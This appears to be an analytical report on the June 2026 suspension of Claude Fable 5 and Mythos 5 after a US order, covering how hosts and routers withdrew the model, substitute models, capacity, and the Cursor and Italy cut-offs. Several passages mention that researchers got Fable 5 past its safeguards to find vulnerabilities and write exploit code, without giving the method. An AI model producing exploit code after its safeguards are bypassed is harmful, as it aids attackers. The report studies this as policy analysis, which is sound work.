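When one host stops serving a model, a router tries the others, so a lab has to get every host to stop if it wants to withdraw a closed-weight model completely. Anthropic had to do this at short notice in June 2026, when a US government order led it to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time a government's intervention had led a company to suspend general access to a model.

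### An order about some users that stopped all of them

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and anyone could buy it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few approved partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

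The order came on 12 June. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models inside or outside the United States.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the US order did not require a general shutdown. On its face, an American customer could have kept using Fable 5. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check anyone's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Routers would have made such a check even harder, since they can send their customers' requests under their own accounts. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

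### The night of 12 June

Several public records give times for that evening. All of them are in US Eastern Time here.

- 5:21 pm: Anthropic receives the directive.
- 8:50 pm: Claude's status page announces that Anthropic has suspended access, according to the copy in Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).
- 9:01 pm: The programmer Simon Willison can still use Fable 5 on Anthropic's website and in Claude Code, its coding tool.
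- 9:26 pm: Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announces that it is cutting off access too.
- 9:59 pm: Willison's requests to Anthropic's API start to fail.

Willison wrote a script that sent the word "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The 36th attempt, just before 9:58 pm, got a greeting back. About a minute later, the 37th got a 404 "not found" error, with a message that Fable 5 was not available and that he should use Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. His API access ended about 4 hours 38 minutes after the directive arrived.

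Willison's account covers one person's access by one route, so other customers may have lost access earlier or later. He doesn't record when the website stopped working for him. The status page had announced the suspension 69 minutes before his last request failed. Anthropic may have posted the notice before it acted or cut customers off in stages, and his log fits either explanation.

The government may have expected a faster response. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that an unnamed source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to pull the model. If the 90 minutes began at 5:21 pm, the deadline was 6:51 pm, and Willison still had access more than three hours after that. The timeline Anthropic published doesn't include a deadline, though.

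### Who can switch off a copy in the cloud

Four companies ran Fable 5 when it was released. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* lists the routes as Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure, which sells Claude through a service called Foundry. Switching the model off on Anthropic's servers did not affect the copies run by the other three companies.

AWS's notice is the clearest public evidence of what Anthropic and Amazon each did. In the copy kept by Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), AWS wrote that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, so Amazon had to cut off the copies on Bedrock. The notice doesn't give the minute those copies stopped responding, so it is unclear whether Bedrock customers lost the model before or after Willison did.

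This follows from how the clouds sell models. A Bedrock customer signs in with an Amazon account, and Amazon checks that the account may use the model, runs the model and bills the customer. Microsoft's customers similarly reach Claude through an existing Azure account and use Azure's authentication, billing and network controls, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

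The cloud company can therefore refuse one account's requests, remove the model from its catalog or shut down the servers that run it. The lab can ask for any of these, and presumably a contract obliges the cloud company to agree.

The lab may not even see the prompts that customers send to its models through a cloud provider. To use Fable 5, Bedrock customers had to change a setting so that Amazon would share their prompts with Anthropic, which kept them for up to 30 days to look for misuse. Google's customers also had to turn on data sharing. Anthropic made this a special condition for Fable 5, which suggests that labs don't normally receive prompts from these clouds.

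A cloud company could also stop serving a model against the lab's wishes. A bigger problem for a halt would be a host that kept running a model after the lab withdrew it. The lab would have to enforce its contract, and failover would send customers to that host in the meantime. Every host appears to have complied in June, so this situation was not tested.

A host can also have several copies. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model in two of Amazon's regions (groups of data centers in one part of the world) on 10 June and in five on 1 July. Customers can often send requests to more than one region. The words "all regions" in AWS's notice matter because switching off Virginia alone would have left a copy running in Sweden.

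There is less evidence for the other two clouds. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (State of AI, 2026) lists Foundry among the platforms that lost the model at once, but gives no times. Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google Cloud vice president, announced in a post on 9 June that Fable 5 was on sale there. The best evidence that Google later stopped selling it is indirect. On 30 June Anthropic promised to "re-enable access" on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry, which implies that all three had been off.

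### What routers and other products did

With all four hosts off, routers could no longer get an answer from Fable 5, and most of them told their customers so.

The model was offline on OpenRouter. *Claude Fable 5 Status*, a page from the independent monitoring service AI Pulse, which tested Anthropic's API and OpenRouter every five minutes, listed it as still suspended. OpenRouter kept a page with the model's description and its price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Such a page doesn't show that requests will succeed, so anyone who counted listings during the suspension could have wrongly concluded that Fable 5 was still on sale.

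Vercel, which hosts web applications and runs a router called AI Gateway, suspended the model for all users. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel said it didn't know if or when access would return. Four days after its competitor Netlify announced the model's launch in *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026), Netlify added a warning to the announcement that requests would fail. GitHub (2026) removed the model from every version of Copilot, its coding assistant.

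*Duo* (2026), an incident record from the software development platform GitLab, reports that GitLab's chat assistant had high error rates because users were still selecting Fable 5. Users could get an answer by manually choosing another model. GitLab's engineers then removed Fable 5 from the product, which ended the errors, but users still had to choose a replacement themselves. Nothing in the record suggests that GitLab had model fallback for this case.

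In *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, the router LLM Gateway said it had closed both of its routes to the model, through Anthropic and through Bedrock. Requests then returned a 410 error, which means permanently gone, and automatic routing skipped the model. But LLM Gateway attributed the suspension to a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic and didn't mention the directive, so the cause may have been a separate dispute.

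No published test shows Fable 5 answering a customer between the night of 12 June and the end of the controls. One outlet reported an early return but retracted the story on 22 June, in Tech Jacks Solutions' *[Withdrawn] Earlier Report That the Fable 5 API Had Been Restored* (2026), because Anthropic's status page contradicted it.

The government authorized one exception on 26 June, when it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, roughly 100 of them according to Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, these organizations were using that model again four days before the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. The halt had blocked access to the weights without destroying them, so Anthropic could restore access for a few customers at a time.

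### How access came back

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic said Fable 5 would return the next day on its own platforms, and on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible" after that.

The actual order may have been different. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude under a contract with Anthropic, got an answer from Fable 5 on Bedrock at 2:50 am Eastern Time on 1 July. *AI News Today July 3 2026* (Build Fast with AI, 2026) gives the only published time for the general return, 3:31 pm that day. If both times are right, at least one route through Amazon was open more than 12 hours before Anthropic's own platforms. But Build Fast with AI is a weak source, and Anthropic's updates give only the date.

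Bedrock also restored access only partially. Classmethod's request worked with a setting that keeps traffic within three US regions but returned errors with one that can send requests worldwide. A second Bedrock interface, which accepts requests in Anthropic's format, returned a 404 in all five regions. A customer who tried only that interface would have concluded that the model was still suspended.

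The routers Vercel and Netlify quickly followed, restoring the model on 1 July (Zheng, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, 2026; Netlify, *Claude Fable 5 reactivated in AI Gateway*, 2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* says Google Cloud and Foundry customers got access soon after Anthropic's own customers, but gives no date for either.

Customers got the same model back with stricter filtering. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so some customers were still using the replacement for part of their work after the halt ended.

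### Where Fable 5's users went

Most of the companies involved directed users to Anthropic's other models. AWS named Opus 4.8 in its notice, as Anthropic did in its error message, and GitHub, Vercel and AI Pulse pointed to Claude models that still worked. Kilo was an exception and recommended models from other labs. If users followed the majority's advice, many stayed with Anthropic and fewer moved to other providers than one might expect.

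The most detailed traffic figures are in Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), a monthly report on its router. In its four days on sale, Fable 5 reached 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8. If all of Fable 5's requests had moved to Opus 4.8 after the suspension, Opus 4.8's requests would have risen by about a fifth. Many of Fable 5's early users had presumably been on Opus 4.8 the week before, so much of that increase would have come from users returning to it.

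Vercel's monthly totals are consistent with some customers moving to OpenAI. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. Total spending on the router grew 27%, so spending on Anthropic's models still grew by about 19%, and spending on OpenAI's by about 54%.

But June's figures include nearly two weeks from before the halt. OpenAI's share of tokens also fell over the same month, from 12.5% to 10.3%, which Vercel says is because customers sent OpenAI less work, but of a more expensive kind. Vercel doesn't connect either change to Fable 5.

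The growth in use of open-weight models is just as hard to interpret. Their share of Vercel's tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, but the rise began before anyone lost access to Fable 5. GLM 5.2, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, became available on 16 June, and its daily volume grew about 50-fold by the end of the month. Some of its users may have been looking for a replacement for Fable 5. But a cheap and capable new model would have grown quickly anyway, and growth measured from a model's first day looks large because usage starts low.

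Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, estimates what share of them pay each AI lab. The share paying Anthropic was 41% in May, according to MEXC. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* puts it at 43.5% in July, up from about 42.4% in June, so the share rose through the suspension. This makes a mass departure from Anthropic unlikely. However, a firm that halved its spending would still count as a customer, and so would one that moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

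Anthropic seems to have lost some money. Its revenue growth "took a hit in June," largely because of the restrictions on Fable 5, and has since rebounded, according to a Financial Times article reproduced on the Link mailing list. Slower growth could mean that existing customers went to competitors, moved to a cheaper Claude model or waited, or that fewer new customers came because of the restrictions.

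IsDown, which tracks service incidents, lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 pm on 12 June, four minutes after Willison's access ended. A rush of users from Fable 5 might explain the errors, but IsDown lists no cause, and Opus 4.8 had more errors over the next few days.

The evidence makes displacement plausible, and several companies advised it, but nobody has published a measurement of it. A proper measurement would take the accounts that used Fable 5 before the suspension, record what they sent to each model afterwards, and compare them with similar accounts that had never used Fable 5. Routers should have the records to do this. Ramp may too, since Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* describes a Ramp product that tracks firms' daily token use.

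Even a good measurement would be a limited guide to other halts. Fable 5 had been on sale for only four days, so few firms could have built much that depended on it. Even in July, when Fable 5 was available all month, Opus 4.8 led Ramp's ranking of Claude models by spending. Willison thinks this is partly because of Fable 5's price. Withdrawing a model that thousands of firms had relied on for a year would disrupt far more work, and their customers might behave differently.

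### When only one host stops

In June, Anthropic wanted every copy of the model shut off. Halting a model at a single host has much less effect, and how much less depends on how many other companies have the weights.

Fable 5 is a closed-weight example. LLM Reference's directory page *Claude Fable 5 on Vercel AI Gateway*, dated 9 November 2026, lists eight providers for it, but these include routers such as Vercel's, so the number of hosts is smaller. The table uses the four from LiteLLM's June list.

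For an open-weight example, take DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had more than 40 providers on OpenRouter in the autumn, according to DonanımHaber.

| Who stops | Claude Fable 5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud company | The other three hosts still serve it | At least 40 providers still serve it |
| The lab, on its own servers only | Amazon, Google and Microsoft still serve it | The other hosts still serve it |
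| The lab and every host it can instruct | Nobody serves it | Hosts that downloaded the weights can carry on |
| Every host based in the United States | Nobody serves it, since all four are American | Hosts elsewhere still serve it |

The two models look alike in the first two rows. With either one, a customer whose router has accounts at several hosts might notice only a slower reply. The models differ in the third row because DeepSeek can't recall weights that other companies have downloaded. The fourth row assumes that a government could make all those companies comply, and whether it could is both a legal and a technical question.

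New hosts for an open-weight model can appear quickly. MiniMax M3 came out in June, and Kilo was soon offering it from Fireworks AI, Morph and Parasail as well as MiniMax. After Fable 5 went offline, MiniMax advertised M3's open weights. Customers can also run the model on their own machines, where no provider's halt affects them.

A particular customer may not be able to move easily to every host that serves a model. LLM Gateway had routes to only two of Fable 5's four hosts, Anthropic and Amazon. If both had stopped, its customers would have lost the model while Google and Microsoft still served it. A firm with its own cloud accounts might also need to change settings first. Fable 5 required the data-sharing permissions on Bedrock and Vertex AI, and in the business versions of GitHub Copilot it stayed off until an administrator enabled it. A firm that had not changed these settings before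 a halt would have had to do so during it, possibly after consulting its lawyers about who may keep its prompts.

Open-weight traffic can also be more concentrated than the number of hosts suggests. DeepSeek's own servers handled 22.6% of all tokens on Vercel's router in June, according to Vercel, which counts tokens by the company that serves the model. If DeepSeek had switched those servers off, more than a fifth of the router's traffic would have needed another host immediately.

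## Whether the remaining models can do the same work

When no host can serve the model a customer wants, the customer must use another or go without. After the US directive of June 2026, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what had alarmed the government. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, all found the software vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one exploit demonstration.

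If these results are right, even halting every closed-weight model wouldn't have removed this ability, because customers could have run Kimi K2.7 on their own machines.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, and its post gives neither success rates nor the amount of help the models received. The help could matter a good deal, because finding a flaw in code known to contain one is easier than searching a large program for unreported flaws. The tests also covered only one reported technique, which Anthropic says "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities."

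Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so other models might have been good substitutes for it while its classifiers worked, but not for what it could do if someone bypassed them completely. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody was known to have done so.

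Anthropic has since proposed a way to grade jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak scores low on "capability gain" if weaker, widely available models can already do what it unlocks. A government considering a halt could apply the same test to the model itself by asking what people can do with it that they couldn't do with the remaining models. Ideally, someone who neither sells the model nor wants it stopped would run the tests.

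### How far behind the alternatives are

General benchmarks give a rough idea of what users lose when the best model disappears. The investor Tunguz tracks the best open-weight model's score as a percentage of the best score by any model, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. That percentage averaged 47.5% in the first 13 weeks of his data and 70.9% in the last 13. It peaked at about 80% in the week of 25 May 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 45.27 and the leading model 56.31. The recent average is below that peak, so the gap evidently doesn't shrink steadily. It presumably widens whenever a lab releases a new leading model, as Anthropic did in June.

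Ramp Economics Lab wrote in August that open models were getting to within a few months of the leading models. On that estimate, a customer who loses the best closed model and switches to an open one would get roughly the capability the best model had a few months earlier.

An index score doesn't show what share of a customer's work a model can do. A model with 80% of the leader's score may handle nearly everything a customer-service bot needs and still fail many of the hardest programming tasks. A moderate gap in scores can also mean many more failures. In the SWE-bench Pro results that Kilo published, Fable 5 failed about 20 tasks in 100 and MiniMax M3 about 41, so a firm that switched from Fable 5 to M3 for similar work would have about twice as many failures to catch and repair.

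Leading closed models compete more closely with one another. In July Anthropic let subscribers use Fable 5 at no extra cost for longer than planned. The Decoder's *Anthropic extends free Fable 5 access for subscribers* calls this a likely response to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription and cost less through the API. If so, Anthropic thought many of its customers would accept Sol instead.

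### What breaks when an application changes model

An equally good model can still do worse in an application built around a different one, because developers often spend weeks adjusting their instructions to one model's habits. For example, if the old model kept adding explanations to its answers, they may have told it repeatedly to return only a number. The new model may follow those instructions too strictly and leave out a warning that the user needs.

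Agents also depend on tools, such as programs that search files or run tests. Labs use different formats for a model's requests to these tools. A gateway can translate the format, but it can't make the new model better at using a tool it didn't encounter in training.

Small differences in reliability compound over a long job. Suppose an agent has to make 20 correct tool requests in a row and can't recover from a mistake. A model that gets each request right 99% of the time would finish about 82% of its jobs, while one that is right 97% of the time would finish about 54%. A customer who tested the two models on single requests might well conclude they were interchangeable.

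A job already under way may also be too long for the backup model. Every model has a context limit, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. If an agent has built up a transcript of 600,000 tokens and the backup accepts only 200,000, the program has to cut or summarize the transcript to a third of its length or less, and may lose something that matters.

Switching models also loses the cache. Many providers store the results of processing a long text so they can charge less when the customer sends the same text again, but the stored results work only with the model that produced them. Suppose a transcript has 200,000 tokens, the normal price is $5 per million tokens, and cached text costs a tenth of that. Sending the transcript again costs 10 cents while the cache exists and $1 on the first request to a new model. The price drops again once the new provider has its own cache, so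 this is mainly a one-time cost, but every running agent incurs it at once.

Models also refuse different requests. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some probably harmless requests, with a wider margin than in any earlier launch. A security team that switched to a less capable model might therefore get more of its ordinary work done. Requests that Fable 5's classifiers block already go to Opus 4.8, which found the vulnerabilities from the Amazon report in Anthropic's tests. The new classifier may therefore not stop a user from finding them unless Opus 4.8's safeguards also intervene.

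Some organizations can't use a new model until people have approved it. A bank's lawyers may need to check where the provider stores customers' data, and its risk staff may need to repeat tests they ran on the old model. Software can switch models in seconds, but a firm that hasn't approved a backup in advance may wait weeks before it can use one.

A firm can measure its own loss by running a sample of past jobs through both models, first with nothing else changed and then after engineers have adapted the prompts and tools to the new model. The first comparison estimates the loss during a sudden halt with automatic fallback, and the second estimates the loss that would remain after a few weeks. Labs generally choose benchmark settings that suit their own models, so published results are closer to the second estimate and probably understate the loss in the first days.

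### What businesses choose when they have a choice

Businesses regularly use cheaper models in place of the best one to save money. Ramp Economics Lab, which can see how firms divide their spending, published figures in its August letter for Fable 5's first full month back on sale. Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on its models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending on its models.

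Ramp's figures imply that a Fable 5 token cost firms about twice as much as a Sol token or the average token from Anthropic's other models. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian concludes that Fable 5's better performance wasn't worth the price to most firms. Without it, those firms would have lost a small part of their AI use.

According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol were handling 45% of firms' tokens by September, up from the start of July but down from a peak of 53% in August. Some companies told Ramp they had made cheaper models the default for all staff because these were still very good. The effective price of a million tokens had fallen 41% since March, from $1.15 to 68 cents, partly because the labs cut their prices.

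The top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, according to Fortune (2026). These firms cut their spending from $7,976 per employee in July to $7,205 in August, though Ramp cautions that many engineers take holidays in August and that figures for so few firms are volatile. The median firm spent only $11.95 per employee in July, so it probably has much less built on any one model.

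Relatively few businesses have adopted open-weight models. Ramp estimates this from payments to platforms that offer them. The share of AI-buying businesses that pay such platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to an August article in Fortune (2026), and Ramp puts it at 6.4% a month later. These figures probably overstate open-weight use, because the platforms also sell closed models.

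Much of the substitution in Ramp's data therefore seems to be between models from the same lab, for example from Claude Opus to Claude Sonnet. This is good evidence that many firms could cope if a lab withdrew only its most expensive model, but much weaker evidence that they could cope if the whole lab were halted, which would remove its cheaper models too.

The firms also chose which work to move, and presumably started with the easy jobs. Some of the remaining 45% may be work for which they couldn't find an adequate cheaper model, and some may be work that nobody has tried to move. Ramp can't tell these apart, because it measures payments and tokens, not the quality of the results. A halt would force both kinds to move at once. Ramp's figures on individual models also come from a sample that leans toward technology companies.

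Tunguz calculates that the models OpenRouter's customers used in one week of August, weighted by tokens, scored about 77% as high as the best model available. The customers paid about 50 cents per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5 by his measure. His figures probably overstate how willing AI users in general are to accept a weaker model, because customers who need the strongest one may be more likely to buy it directly from its lab, and OpenRouter doesn't count that usage.

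### The cut-off that OpenAI called off

A forced switch would be better evidence than a voluntary one, and in August 2026 one seemed to be coming. Cursor, a popular coding tool, let programmers choose between models from several labs. SpaceX, which also makes the Grok models, had just bought the company behind Cursor for $60 billion. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. It said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. In the meantime, Cursor would get no new OpenAI models.

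Cursor's users had 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for, while Fable 5's users had a few hours at best. Seventy-six days is long enough to test a replacement on real work and get it approved, so a smooth change in November would have been weak evidence of how firms handle a sudden halt.

The programmers would also have had several ways to keep working. Grok 4.5 was already available on every Cursor plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). They could also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, according to *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC. Or they could leave Cursor for Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. A drop in OpenAI traffic at Cursor would therefore not have shown how many programmers accepted another lab's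 model, since some would have kept using OpenAI's models in Codex.

IDC expects the dispute to push companies toward closer integration between a model and the software around it. That may improve the products, but it would also make the model harder to replace on its own.

Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of user traffic, according to Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition*. He had reason to make the loss sound small. The share may also understate how much users would miss the models, if users saved them for problems that other models couldn't solve.

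The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new cut-off date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, by which time Cursor had been renamed Grok Build, the two companies announced a new agreement. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, a Reuters report, says the agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including the more capable Astra, and adds protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output.

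OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product it had just paid $60 billion for. If either guess is right, at least one of the companies thought users would notice the loss, but the agreement came before anyone could find out whether they would.

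### Italy's weeks without ChatGPT

An earlier cut-off did take effect in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from the end of March 2023 until late April. Two economists at Monash University in Australia used the ban to study how programmers work without the chatbot.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed 36,358 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Some were in Italy and the rest in Austria, France and Spain, where ChatGPT remained available. The economists compared the working days from 27 to 30 March with those from 3 to 6 April. They subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy to remove anything that affected all four equally, such as the approach of Easter. They also allowed for different trends in Italy and the other countries.

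The researchers recorded each day whether a user had produced any output, such as new code, and whether the user had closed an issue (a reported bug or other task). They counted users as experienced if their GitHub accounts dated from before 2017.

| Users | Average share of days with output | Effect of the ban | Average share of days with an issue closed | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
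| All | 23.1% | +0.6 points, not significant | 1.4% | −0.45 points, significant |
| Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 points, weakly significant | 0.9% | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 points, not significant | 2.0% | −0.8 points, weakly significant |

"Significant" here means that chance alone would produce so large an effect less than 5% of the time, and "weakly significant" less than 10%.

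Across all users, the ban had no clear effect on output. The margin of error runs from a drop of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 2.1, so a large general loss is unlikely. The fall in closed issues is almost a third of the average, though it is small in absolute terms because programmers rarely close issues on a given day. Less experienced users seem to have produced more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have slowed these users down with its mistakes or distracted them.

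*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported a much more dramatic result, a fall of around 50% in Italian programmers' output in the first two working days of the ban. That figure covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organization on their profiles. They released something on about 2.4% of days, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of output showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users without an organization. The 2024 paper replaced this version, and the 50% figure shouldn't be used to estimate how much output programmers in general lose when a model becomes unavailable.

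The small effect doesn't show that other models were good substitutes. GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard were also available, but both had launched only weeks earlier, so few Italian programmers are likely to have relied on them. Some programmers probably got around the ban. On its first working day, Google searches in Italy jumped for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Many programmers may not have depended on ChatGPT, because it was only four months old.

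A similar ban would probably disrupt more work now. In 2023 programmers typed questions into ChatGPT and copied the answers. Agents now carry out whole jobs, and an organization that uses them may no longer have enough people free to take those jobs back.

### Which work is easy to move

The remaining models come closest to matching a halted one on routine work, such as summarizing documents, answering customers' questions or making ordinary changes to code. Firms that have made cheaper models their default evidently find them good enough. Anthropic's tests suggest that they are also good enough to find some simple security flaws. Halting one model does little to keep people from this work, and users mostly lose the time it takes to switch.

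Hard programming tasks and long agent jobs suffer more from a switch to another model. The other model may finish most of them, but people have to find and fix the failures, and a mistake early in a job can spoil everything after it. For an important job, customers may prefer to wait for the original model if they expect the halt to be short.

In a few cases, only one lab may have the capability. The best candidate is Mythos 5's skill at exploiting vulnerabilities, though the evidence is Anthropic's own claim, made in June 2026 before OpenAI released GPT-6. If the claim was true then, halting Mythos 5 would have removed that level of skill from the market until another lab matched it. Open models trail by a few months on general tests, but this is only a rough guide to how long that might take, because a lab can catch up faster in one skill than in another. If a competitor already has an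 unreleased model that is just as good, the capability could return as soon as that lab decides to sell it.

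## Whether the remaining providers can carry the extra traffic

A customer who has found a good substitute still needs its provider to have chips free to run it. The remaining providers can absorb a halt only if this holds:

share of traffic that fails over × halted provider's load ≤ the others' spare capacity

Load is the computing that a provider's requests need at a given moment, and spare capacity is how much more load the other providers could serve at that moment.

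In a hypothetical market, three providers carry loads of 40, 35 and 25 units, and the largest stops. The other two were carrying 60 units at 80% of capacity, so they can serve 75 in total and have 15 to spare, enough for 37.5% of the halted provider's traffic. If half of that traffic fails over to them, 20 units arrive and 5 go unserved.

If a provider with 40% of the market halts and all its traffic fails over, 25 units go unserved and total AI use falls from 100 units to 75, even though every customer tried to switch. The loss depends heavily on the halted provider's size. If the smallest provider stopped instead, the other two would have 18.75 units spare, enough for three quarters of its traffic.

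The spare capacity also has to be where the traffic goes. Of the 15 spare units, the provider with a load of 35 has 8.75 and the other has 6.25. If every customer has listed the larger provider as first backup, perhaps because they all copied a router's recommended settings, it receives 20 units and has room for 8.75. The rest fail a second time and can reach the third provider only if the customer has an account there. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar problem inside its own network on 14 July. A routing change sent ChatGPT's web traffic to only part of the available capacity. That part overloaded, and some users got errors for about 40 minutes.

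Withdrawing a single model strains capacity much less than halting a whole provider, because the chips that ran the model are still available. When Fable 5 went offline, its hosts could presumably use the same chips to serve more Opus 4.8 traffic.

Labs rarely publish how much spare capacity they have. They can't add much quickly, according to TianPan.co's *LLM provider reliability trap* (2026), an engineer's blog post. An ordinary web service can start thousands of extra servers in minutes, but getting more GPUs, the chips that run most large models, takes months. There are also signs that labs have little capacity to spare. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 4 March a scheduling system ran a large batch of queued tasks at once, which briefly reduced the capacity available for models. Customers of several models got errors or slow answers for half an hour.

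### Retries, rate limits and priority

Software that resends failed requests can turn a small shortage into a large one. In the invented market, suppose half the halted provider's traffic fails over to the remaining providers, so that they receive 80 units of demand but have only 75 units of capacity. They refuse requests at random, and the software resends each refused request immediately, up to three times.

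If refusing a request uses no capacity, the providers still serve 75 units, but half of all attempts now fail. One request in 16 fails four times in a row, which accounts for the 5 unserved units. The providers receive 80 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 150 units of attempts, twice what they can serve.

In practice a refusal does take some work, since the provider has to accept the connection and check the key. If it takes a tenth as much work as an answer, the shortfall without retries would be just under 6 units. With three immediate retries, about 70% of attempts would fail, the providers would serve only about 61 units, and the shortfall would be about 19.

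The overload can then outlast its cause. If demand fell to 74 units, one unit below capacity, retries already in progress would keep the providers overloaded, and they would serve only about 66 units. Circuit breakers and longer delays between attempts reduce this effect.

OpenAI's systems had a comparable failure on 2 June, though customers' retries didn't cause it. According to OpenAI (2026), a configuration change made an internal service connect repeatedly to a system that several products shared and use up capacity there. ChatGPT users had trouble logging in, and API customers waited longer for answers. Codex users got 429 errors even though they hadn't exceeded their rate limits, because the fault had also affected the system that enforces those limits. A router that received those errors would have treated the customer as over its limit and tried another provider.

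Rate limits normally protect a provider by capping what each customer can send and refusing the excess before it takes up a model's time. They also affect whose requests fail when capacity runs short. With 80 units of demand and 75 of capacity, about 6% of all requests fail if the two surviving providers treat everyone alike. If they serve their existing customers first, none of those customers' requests fail, but a quarter of the displaced requests do.

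A displaced firm may therefore get poor service even when its backup provider has room, because its account there may be new or rarely used, with a usage limit far below what its main provider allowed. Some customers can pay for better treatment, such as the "Priority Processing" that OpenAI sells alongside ordinary pay-as-you-go access. On 2 June, however, customers of both had to wait, because the delay came before their requests reached a model.

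### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within a few hours of each other. The table gives the main times in Pacific Time, mostly from ITPro and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | An "infrastructure issue" |
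| Grok | 6:30 am | About 10:05 am | An outage at a data center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 7:43 am | Fix at about 8:17 am, incident closed later | A "routing error" |

ITPro says OpenAI closed its incident at 9:15 am, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and Tauschek put it at 9:55. OpenAI recorded a second period of errors after the first fix, which may explain the difference. Most reports describe a recovery within two to three hours. Grok took three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

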